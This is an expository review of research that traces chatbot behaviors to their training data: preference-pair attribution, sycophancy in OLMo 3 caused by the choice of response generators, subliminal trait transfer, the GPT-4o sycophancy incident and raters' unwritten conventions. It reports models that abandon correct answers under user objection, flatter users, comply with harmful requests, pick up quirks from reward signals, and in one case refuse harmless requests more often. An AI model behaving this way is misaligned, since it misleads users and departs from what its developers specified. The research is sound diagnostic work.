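To check the ranking, they changed the data and repeated DPO from the earlier model. They measured harmful responses to 120 requests from real chatbot conversations:

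| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Drop every pair with a response from any of four response generators | 84% |

The behavior vector, which the researchers call a probe, worked better here than a gradient-based method or a language model that scored toxicity, though both outperformed it when only a few pairs were removed. The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two. Swapping labels slightly lowered scores on grade-school math, and the changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

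The 84% is hard to compare with the other figures. If all 20 response generators had supplied equal numbers of answers, dropping four would have removed about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first row. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four, and 84% is the result for the best set.

Goodfire suggests that the dataset contains systematically mislabeled pairs. However, GPT-4o, not a human rater, graded the responses using a rubric. The highest-scoring response was labeled chosen, and a random other response was labeled rejected. If the rubric gave more credit for following instructions than for refusing, the labels were correct under the written rules. They could also reflect GPT-4o's own habits or the mix of generators. The ranking finds the pairs but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

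The researchers also compared random prompts with random training pairs, without choosing a behavior first. When they grouped similar results, they found clusters for longer greetings, changes in formatting and compliance with harmful requests. In one cluster, the training pairs rewarded refusal but the model had learned to comply. This approach might reveal a behavior nobody suspected, although the researchers don't claim it would have found the one they studied.

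### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

An ordinary influence function measures how much each training example affects a particular output, so it can pick out examples that merely share words with that output. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a high score for a property may come from another feature that tends to occur with that property.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how training examples affect the strength of a concept, such as "evil," in the model's activations. In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned privacy and identity checks. Standard influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. A simplified version without gradients took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of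 nearly 20 minutes. It often worked about as well, but sometimes failed when the training data looked very different from the behavior, as when training on wrong math answers made a model more "evil."

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used representation gradient tracing, which summarizes each example by its activations at the end of the prompt and a gradient showing how those activations should change to begin the response. They planted harmful examples among ordinary training data and ranked all the examples by similarity to a harmful output. For each of the three models tested, at least 98% of the top 100 were planted examples, compared with 43% to 56% for the best competing method. Representation gradient tracing can also highlight the words in an example that mattered most. Planted examples are probably easier to find than a rater habit, which may affect thousands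 of ordinary-looking pairs.

### When reinforcement learning comes between label and behavior

The analysis by Min and colleagues stops at the reward model. In RLHF, tracing a chatbot's behavior back to a label would also require finding the rollouts that taught it the behavior. (Rollouts are the answers a chatbot writes during reinforcement learning.)

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this step with BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments and controls in which the cause is known. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten examples introduced the association, and then some rollouts containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps. In a similar earlier experiment, removing the rollouts that had earned the bonus reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing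 random rollouts had no effect.

An attribution method should therefore rank the rewarded rollouts highest. Nautiyal compared methods that look for the behavior with a control that ranks rollouts only by the size of their gradients. The table shows the share of top-ranked rollouts that had earned the bonus in three runs with identical settings:

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
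| Similarity to the behavior | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Methods that target the behavior seem to work at more than four times the rate of chance, but the control, with no information about the behavior, did about as well and beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

This happened because the training algorithm compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing if they are all equal. The planted bonus made the rewards differ, which produced large gradients. Ranking steps by gradient size therefore finds those where the model learned something, regardless of what it learned. Among those steps, every method necessarily performed close to chance, because all rollouts in a step shared one gradient and no method could tell them apart.

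Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each of a set of newly generated answers and corrected for fluency, since answers with "QZXBT" had become the ones the model found most natural. The AUC for picking out answers with the behavior was:

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behavior | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

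A researcher who did only the second run would conclude that similarity works and size doesn't, but the first run suggests the opposite. Just generating new answers from the second run's model lowered the similarity score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The behavior also varied, appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

In all three runs, the gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone did point in the same direction as a target taken from real responses containing it. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole answers, at least for behaviors that depend on a few words.

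The study used one small model, one algorithm and an artificial behavior, so these failures may not carry over to DPO or to reward models. The controls would still be useful there, because an attribution method that can't beat a ranking by gradient size hasn't been shown to find the cause of a particular behavior.

### From examples to clauses and raters

Even perfect attribution only identifies examples and doesn't explain why they were labeled as they were. Suppose a chatbot tells users to see a doctor after trivial questions about diet, and attribution traces this behavior to 5,000 pairs in which raters chose such answers. The pairs look the same whether the raters were applying a medical safety clause in the guidelines or following a habit of their own.

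A developer can connect the examples with their causes only if each label comes with a record. The record should list the rater, the batch, the version of the guidelines, the model that generated the response, and the clause the rater applied, if any. Raters should note the clause as they label, as in guideline-centered annotation. Goodfire could test the effect of dropping four generators only because OLMo 2's data showed which model had written each response.

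With such records, the developer can add up influence by group. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that a group's estimated influence on a prediction or on test loss is the sum of its members' influences. The example below uses invented scores for nine labels. A positive score means that the label makes the chatbot recommend a doctor more often.

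| Pair | Influence | Clause cited | Rater | Batch | Guideline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | Medical safety | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +7 | None | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | +6 | None | B | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | Be concise | B | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | +8 | None | C | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | +5 | Medical safety | C | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | +6 | None | A | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | +7 | None | B | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | −2 | Be concise | C | 3 | 2 |

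The total is 38. Labels citing no clause contribute 34, those citing medical safety 9, and those citing the conciseness clause −5. The 34 points come from all three raters (13, 13 and 8), so one rater's quirk can't explain them. Labels citing no clause also have similar averages under both versions of the guidelines (7 and 6.5), so the revision is an unlikely cause. This pattern suggests that the behavior comes from an unwritten convention.

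If nearly all the influence came from rater B, the behavior would look like that rater's quirk. If the influence came from one batch, the developer could check who had reviewed that batch and what advice raters were getting at the time. If the influence began with version 2 and came from labels citing a new clause, the written rule would be the likely source.

The clause a rater cites may not be the real reason for the choice, and raters in a hurry may leave the field blank. If one generator wrote most of the answers recommending a doctor, and its answers were also more accurate, the table could show the same pattern even if raters had no convention about doctors. A group can also have a large total just because it contains many labels, so the developer should look at averages too.

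Koh and colleagues tested how well summed influence predicts the effect of removing a group of examples. They built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, each with 0.25% to 25% of the dataset's examples. The predictions ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the effect, as in the Paris example.

They also grouped examples by the person who wrote them, using MultiNLI, a dataset in which crowdworkers wrote sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral toward a given sentence. The summed influence of each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effect of removing them. The number of examples a worker had written didn't predict that worker's influence, and workers who improved the model on one genre often made it worse on another. A developer therefore can't identify the most important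 raters just by counting their labels.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) also proposed using influence functions to estimate how individual labelers affect predictions. But Koh and colleagues used simple models that meet the formula's assumptions, and they left open whether their results hold for neural networks. None of these studies summed influence by guideline clause.

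### Checking the answer by retraining

Because influence scores are estimates, a claim about a group of labels needs a retraining test. The developer removes or relabels the suspected examples, trains again from the same starting model and measures the behavior. To allow for chance, each version needs several runs, and a comparison version should remove an equal number of random examples. For the chatbot that recommends doctors, the results might look like this, again in invented numbers:

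| Training data | Answers that recommend a doctor |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 40% |
| Without an equal number of random health-related pairs | 39% |
| Without the suspected pairs that cite medical safety | 34% |
| Without the suspected pairs that cite no clause | 21% |

If repeated runs differ by only 2 or 3 points, the labels that no guideline clause covers account for much of the behavior, and the clause accounts for less. The developer could then give the same pairs to a different rater pool to see whether the habit is specific to the original raters.

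In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times for each selection method. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores did identify examples that mattered more, but the effect was small, and the remaining examples were enough to teach most of the behavior. The scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, so an attribution for one chatbot may not hold for another trained on the same labels.

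If deleting the suspected labels barely changes the behavior, they may still have helped cause it. A convention can be so common in a dataset that the model still learns it from the remaining labels, and for some behaviors filtering doesn't work at all.

Relabeling has a stronger effect but is harder to interpret. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four fine-tuned models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer the question made the models decline less often. Both rewrites worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

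Rewriting an example or swapping the labels in a preference pair removes the original training signal and adds a new one, so the effect shows how much the example could influence the model, not how much it originally did. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the 63% reduction from removing pairs is therefore better evidence of what those pairs had caused than the 78% reduction from swapping their labels.

Retraining is also expensive. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, reports that checking attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. That would cost about $14,000 at the $2.50 per hour Goodfire assumed. A developer with good label records could spend less by totaling the influence scores for each group of examples and retraining only to test the removal of the two or three groups with the largest totals.

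## Behaviors that come from neither the guidelines nor the raters

A behavior that no guideline clause explains may come from the raters, but it can also come from the response generators, from training that took place before anyone compared answers, or from a reward signal unrelated to the rater pool. Much of the public evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions, so outsiders can repeat one stage of training with a single part changed.

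### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) traced it to the response generators rather than to an unwritten annotator convention. It looks like a typical convention of that kind because a developer is unlikely to ask for it and raters may like answers that agree with them.

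Researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% of the time after it. A final stage of reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

No human convention in the labels could have caused this, because models wrote the answers and either a fixed rule or another model chose the better one. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the rule, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes the chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better. The method requires few resources, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) had reported that a model can learn a lot from the difference between two fairly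 weak answers. About half of the 260,000 pairs came from this rule. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training only on the fixed-rule pairs raised the sycophancy rate to 38%, while training only on the pairs GPT-4.1 judged raised it to 21%.

Blank and colleagues found no example of the behavior in the data. Only 4% of the pairs involved more than one exchange with the user. In 11 of these, the user corrected a fact, but the model never abandoned a correct answer. An AI grader found that chosen answers endorsed the user's opinions about as rarely (5.9%) as rejected ones did (6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. Anyone who read the pairs looking for sycophancy would probably have concluded that the data discouraged it.

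The result depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterward. Testing only those objections would have shown no effect of preference training.

### Learning the difference between two generators

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on the same prompts with different pairs of generators. The log ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate with an R² of 0.76.

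The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why the ratio matters. Suppose one generator writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Let C(y) and R(y) be the probabilities that they write answer y. For two answers, y₁ and y₂, the odds that y₁ is the chosen one are

[C(y₁) / R(y₁)] / [C(y₂) / R(y₂)].

The Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly these odds if the score of each answer is log(C(y) / R(y)). DPO therefore rewards whatever the first generator does more often than the second, even if the first generator rarely does it. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, a ratio of about 23. This could explain how the trained model reached 38%, well above either generator. When the researchers had the model imitate only the chosen answers, its rate rose to only 21%.

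Strictly, the derivation covers only answers like those in the data. It doesn't explain why the effect carries over to arguments with users, which are rare in the data.

The table shows three pairs of generators, each used in both directions. The model's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Wrote the chosen answers (own rate) | Wrote the rejected answers (own rate) | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
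| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

Reversing the labels on the original pairs nearly eliminated the behavior, although the prompts and answers stayed the same. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the first row, and an appendix gives 38.1%.) The reversal also affected performance on a general knowledge test, where 21% of the reversed model's answers named no option, up from 2% before DPO, mostly because it had learned the small model's wordy style and ran out of space.

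Generator size is a rival explanation, because larger models were often more sycophantic. The OLMo-2 results count against it, since the smaller generator was more sycophantic and the trained model gave in more often when that generator wrote the chosen answers. But the Qwen3 results favor it. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B had almost equal sycophancy rates, yet the trained model's rate was far higher when Qwen3-14B wrote the chosen answers. Each arrangement has only one reported result, so it isn't clear how much of this is chance. The generators clearly matter, but probably not only because of their sycophancy rates.

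Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how the same arrangement can create an apparent preference for a style. If two generators use some feature, such as bold text, at rates p₁ and p₂, then someone who sees only that feature can guess which answer is the chosen one with accuracy

1/2 + 1/2 × |p₁ − p₂|.

If the generator of the chosen answers uses bold text 90% of the time and the generator of the rejected answers uses it 30% of the time, bold text alone predicts which answer was chosen with 80% accuracy, even if nobody cares about bold text. More pairs from the same two generators would not lower that accuracy.

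Curci and colleagues generated preference data without raters. The answer from Qwen3-32B was longer than the one from Qwen3-0.6B in 81% of pairs. For answers to grade-school math questions, a classifier given only the formatting separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of generators and 1.00 for another. An analysis of preferences in such data would wrongly attribute a liking for long answers and certain formatting to raters.

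Using more generators should weaken these patterns, because the same model no longer writes every chosen answer. When Curci and colleagues used nine generators, still without a judge, three of the four models they trained improved more on benchmarks than with a single pair of generators. But a pattern can remain in a large pool if better models also tend to share a style.

### How a signal can spread across a dataset

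Filtering with Goodfire's probe had removed most of the harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but when Blank and colleagues used the same probe on sycophancy, removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. They then trained models on random samples of the pairs from the fixed rule. The sycophancy rate was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000, and 31% with 75,000, which is about the same as in the published model. A developer could therefore discard more than 70% of the dataset and still get a model that is about as sycophantic.

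Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation. They represent a behavior by a system prompt s that would produce it, such as an instruction to respond in Spanish. Their hypothesis is that for a user prompt p and a response r,

log P(r given s and p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s),

where ψ and φ turn text into long lists of numbers. A training example then has a small positive or negative correlation with almost any behavior, including unrelated ones, and many small correlations can add up. To test this, they selected the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset that correlated most with an instruction to speak Spanish. The dataset contained no Spanish, but a model trained on the selected pairs responded in Spanish.

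Suppose each of 125,000 pairs pushes a model toward a behavior by a constant 0.01, plus a random amount in either direction with a standard deviation of 1. Only 50.4% of the pairs would push toward the behavior, and someone sorting them by direction would need about 60,000 to tell this from an even split. But over all the pairs, the constant pushes add up to 1,250, while the random ones typically add up to about 350 in either direction.

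Even in this case, filtering would work with an accurate ranking, because removing the 30,000 pairs with the strongest push would more than cancel the total push. So the failed filtering in OLMo 3 is evidence of a diffuse signal only if the probe ranked the pairs well. Blank and colleagues also tried the selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, the 25,000 pairs it picked as most sycophantic had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs. A better ranking than these two might still work.

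Even a diffuse signal may be detectable. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for a system prompt that explains a whole dataset. They first learn a list of numbers that takes the place of a prompt, then have the model put it into words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data. In one test, the dataset contained only number sequences written by a model instructed to love a certain animal, and the method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also recovered descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment from preference pairs selected to produce them. These tests used traits that researchers had deliberately put in the data. If the method also worked on ordinary preference data, a developer could compare the description it produced with the guidelines.

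Choosing generators from a different model family may not prevent such transfer. In 2025, Anthropic reported that preferences hidden in number sequences did not reliably pass between models built on different base models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between base models that differed in architecture and training data.

AI graders can pass on traits too, even if they write none of the text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave graders a favorite animal and had them score invented syllables or numbers written by another model. That model's preferences shifted toward the grader's animal in 17 of 46 usable experiments, but the effects were small. One typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%.

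### Behaviors that earlier training had already taught

Rosser and Lee tested in 2026 whether filtering could remove the habits that OLMo 3 shows after supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, before raters' comparisons play any part. They chose seven behaviors:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
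- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 25,000 documents and ranked the documents for each behavior using an AI grader, probes, activations and influence functions. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of random documents. Only refusal clearly changed. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feelings", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

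One ranking seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but only because the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and so scored low on every behavior.

Rosser and Lee checked their methods on a case with a known cause, a mixture of 6,000 documents of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the documents lowered this to 13.9%, and removing the half that the AI grader ranked highest lowered it to zero. Using influence functions to choose which half to remove lowered it to 12.2%, little better than random removal. At least some of the methods can therefore find a cause that is concentrated in part of the training data.

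Rosser and Lee also trained the model only on coding problems. Most of the behaviors still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase. When they added back the documents ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned.

The researchers give two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviors through faint signals spread across all the documents, including the coding problems. Or the model may have already learned them as part of an assistant persona, so that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-like answers brings them out together. They lean toward the second explanation for most of the behaviors, because OLMo 3 sees a lot of reasoning and instruction-following text late in pretraining. Starting the earlier model's response with "Okay," or counting only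 its usable answers also moved its behavior closer to the fine-tuned model's, and fully closed the gap for some behaviors. They think fine-tuning did teach refusal and the validation of feelings, although filtering removed only refusal.

To save money, Rosser and Lee trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data. Only 49% of the resulting model's responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Full training might teach some of these behaviors more directly and make them easier to filter.

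Experiments that swap the starting model can separate its influence from that of the later data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three runs per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how clearly the models form groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. The base model had more influence, but both scores are low, so it left much of the variation unexplained.

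Other behaviors seem to come after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) looked for seven biases in the activations of base models and found a clear trace of only one, the tendency to follow an answer that the user suggests, so a developer has to test each behavior separately.

### Rewards from outside the rater pool

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company's published specification discouraged sycophancy, so the written rules were not the source.

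OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why a GPT‑4o update made the model sycophantic. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users have no guidelines to follow when they rate answers, and they sometimes favor agreeable ones. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

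Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the flattery may have come from the changes interacting. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the user ratings and kept the other changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. Without OpenAI's account, an outsider might easily have blamed hired raters who liked flattery.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

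During training, the words also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when it reused the model's answers as training data. The personality's instructions called for playful language, but nobody had asked the model to mention goblins. Like "delve", the word could have been mistaken for one the raters preferred.

### From model-made labels to human ones

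The OLMo studies tested data that models had largely written or judged, so applying their results to human raters is an inference. Human raters don't automatically choose the larger model's answer, which should weaken the link between generator and label. But the link would remain if raters usually preferred one generator's answers.

Suppose human raters compare answers from the two generators that use bold text in 90% and 30% of answers, and choose the first generator's answer 80% of the time because it is more accurate. A rule that picks the answer with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, also picks the first generator's answer 80% of the time. Even if bold text has no effect on the raters' choices, the rule matches them 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model could therefore learn to use bold text from raters who never noticed it. No study here shows whether sycophancy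 would spread through human labels in the same way.

### Controls for a tracing study

Before attributing a behavior to raters, a developer should test the model from before preference training. If the behavior is already as common in that model, the labels didn't introduce it, though they may have kept later training from removing it. The test should use several kinds of prompts, since OLMo 3's sycophancy rose sharply under some objections and not at all under others. The earlier model may also need help to answer like an assistant, as in the experiments by Rosser and Lee.

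The developer should then swap the response generators, have raters from the same pool label the new answers under the same guidelines, and retrain. Suppose a chatbot recommends a doctor in 12% of answers before preference training and 40% afterward, but only 18% when retrained with the new generators. Most of the increase then depends on the original generators. But the raters may still have a convention about doctors, since they have few chances to express it if the new generators rarely mention doctors.

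If both answers in each pair come from the same generator, differences between generators can no longer predict the label, which avoids part of this problem. The developer still has to check that the two answers often differ in whether they recommend a doctor, and that the answers recommending one aren't better in other ways.

The financial advice experiment shows why a retraining test needs a comparison with random removal. Removing random documents lowered misalignment by almost 5 points, and without that comparison a developer might have credited the drop to the filter. Planting a known cause also helps, because the developer can check that the method finds it. If the method finds the planted cause but removing the suspected labels works no better than removing random ones, the developer has no evidence that those labels caused the behavior. The cause may still be a convention spread across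 the whole dataset, which only a different rater pool could reveal.

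## Who answers for norms that nobody wrote down

A developer that traces a behavior to its source still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose tests show that a chatbot tells people to see a doctor about trivial diet questions because its raters liked such answers, and that the medical safety clause in their guidelines had little effect. The raters may have been too cautious, or they may have understood better than the developer how people act on dietary advice. In either case, users have been subject to a rule that nobody at the company approved.

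### How unwritten norms cause trouble

Companies publish model specifications partly so that outsiders know what to expect. A business might choose a model for its nutrition app because the developer's specification promises direct answers, and then have to explain to customers why the app keeps sending them to a doctor. The specification could accurately describe what the developer wanted but not how the model behaves, because the training labels also reflected the raters' habits. A model can also depart from its specification without raters causing it, as when GPT-4o became sycophantic although OpenAI's specification discouraged sycophancy.

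An auditor who compares labels with the guidelines can check only the cases that the guidelines settle. Suppose the guidelines settle 700 of 1,000 preference pairs. If raters followed them in 665 of those, the auditor would report 95% compliance. No choice in the other 300 pairs breaks a rule, so raters could pick the answer that recommends a doctor in 270 of them without changing that figure, even though the model would learn from all 1,000 pairs. The auditor might also have the wrong document, since reviewers sometimes work from instructions that raters never see, as in the OpenAI projects that 404 Media described.

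A chatbot's raters can also set norms for everyone who uses it, though even a pool of ten thousand is tiny compared with that public. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), reports that data workers are disproportionately concentrated in the Global South. But where raters live doesn't determine whose norms end up in the labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on data labeling, argues that projects often treat Western norms as the universal standard. Raters with insecure jobs then give the answers they think the client wants, because honest disagreement could cost them money. Raters in Nairobi might therefore apply their own idea of what an American company considers polite.

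Raters' habits can change while every document stays the same. Suppose a developer switches labeling vendors and gives the new raters the same guidelines. On comparisons that the guidelines leave open, the first vendor's raters chose the answer recommending a doctor 70% of the time, and the new raters choose it 50% of the time. If the starting model recommends a doctor in 12% of answers and β is 0.5, the reinforcement learning formula predicts 43% after training on the first vendor's labels and 12% after training on the second's. Users would notice a large change that the guidelines' version history wouldn't record. Turnover at a single vendor could have the same effect. In the survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median respondent had been with their employer for one year, and only 21% had stayed for more than three.

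People can challenge a written rule by quoting it. When a norm is unwritten, a user who thinks the chatbot recommends doctors too readily can only object to individual answers, and the developer can truthfully reply that no policy requires them. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about norms that emerge from averaging many people's labels, calling them "hard to pinpoint, let alone contest". Raters also have no text to cite in an appeal if a reviewer marks down their work for breaking an unwritten norm.

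### What raters report about their instructions

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Half said their employer's stated metrics for remaining in good standing were somewhat unclear, 36% said they were very unclear, and 14% said they were completely clear. 15% thought their training was highly effective, while 36% said it was not effective. At least several times a week, 46% received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

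Some of the comments describe conditions in which conventions could easily form. A fact checker in Florida wrote that instructions often seemed thrown together and were revised three or four times in a row. A GlobalLogic worker said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of AI responses they saw every day. A worker at Telus, another vendor, wished the company would "hold to their own guidelines". A former worker for the platform Outlier, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer with no expertise in the field. The worker said that managers often discouraged appeals and told people to raise their average by completing more tasks.

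These figures need some caution. The report, which Alphabet Workers Union (2025) produced with its parent union and TechEquity, argues for workers' right to bargain. The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. Respondents included writers and content moderators as well as people who rate chatbots. The question about metrics covered how employers judge workers, not what makes one answer better than another. The two are connected, though, because raters who don't know what will count against them have good reason to copy whatever seems to pass review.

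Appealing can also be risky or useless for a worker who may lose the job. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One suspended Outlier worker emailed support and got what looked like a template reply. The worker returned after three months, when a manager who knew them stepped in.

### Three views of the rater's job

Whether a convention is a mistake depends on what raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

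If raters extend the developer's judgment, they should choose as the developer would have chosen. A convention that departs from the developer's wishes is an error, and the developer can overrule it for that reason alone. Coyne counts InstructGPT as an example of this approach because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences".

Raters may instead supply evidence about something other than the developer's opinions, such as whether a dosage is correct or whether a community finds a word offensive. Their agreement might then reveal something the developer had missed, and ignoring it would be irrational. The evidence can still be weak, for example if raters agree only because they all skimmed the answers. Coyne sees raters playing this role in Anthropic's early work, which relied on crowdworkers' own intuitions.

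Finally, raters may have authority. Their decision then gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks they are wrong, much as a legislature's vote binds people who opposed it. The developer would need a better reason than disagreement to override a convention. But Coyne doesn't think people gain this authority just by being hired as raters. They would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to accept their authority, at least implicitly. Commercial rater pools that developers screen for agreement with their own staff don't qualify, so this third role probably describes few of the conventions in today's models.

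A single answer can involve more than one role. Whether a symptom needs medical attention is a factual question, on which raters provide evidence but doctors provide better evidence. How formally to phrase the advice is a question of style, and Coyne thinks the developer's wishes should usually decide it. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, Coyne favors giving authority to a representative group, even though who won is a factual question. The paper therefore recommends labeling different qualities separately, with raters, instructions and checks suited to each. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

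Raters often don't know which role they have. InstructGPT's raters, for example, could have taken the request for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs as a question about company policy, personal judgment or public opinion. Coyne suspects that such wording partly explains why raters often disagree. The ambiguity also makes a convention harder to interpret, because the developer can't tell whether raters were reporting their own views or guessing at the company's. More specific questions would help. The developer could ask "Which best fits company policy?" to have raters extend its own judgment, or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" to gather evidence about the public.

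Coyne also warns about "responsibility laundering". A company could claim that it deferred to experts or the public when it had actually selected raters who agreed with its staff and overruled them when they didn't. The raters would then seem partly responsible for harmful answers, although the company had kept control. Unwritten conventions are well suited to this excuse. For example, a developer could blame its raters for liking long answers when its own hiring test had screened out everyone who preferred short ones.

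### Keeping a convention or overriding it

One argument for keeping a convention is that raters may know things the developer doesn't. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that researchers too often treat disagreement between raters as noise. They cite a study in which people were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and others in which men's views of street safety missed risks that women experience. A developer who corrected the unusual labels in such cases would discard the most useful ones. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a rater whose label is far from the average may belong to the affected community and understand the context best. In that case, the average label may be prejudiced.

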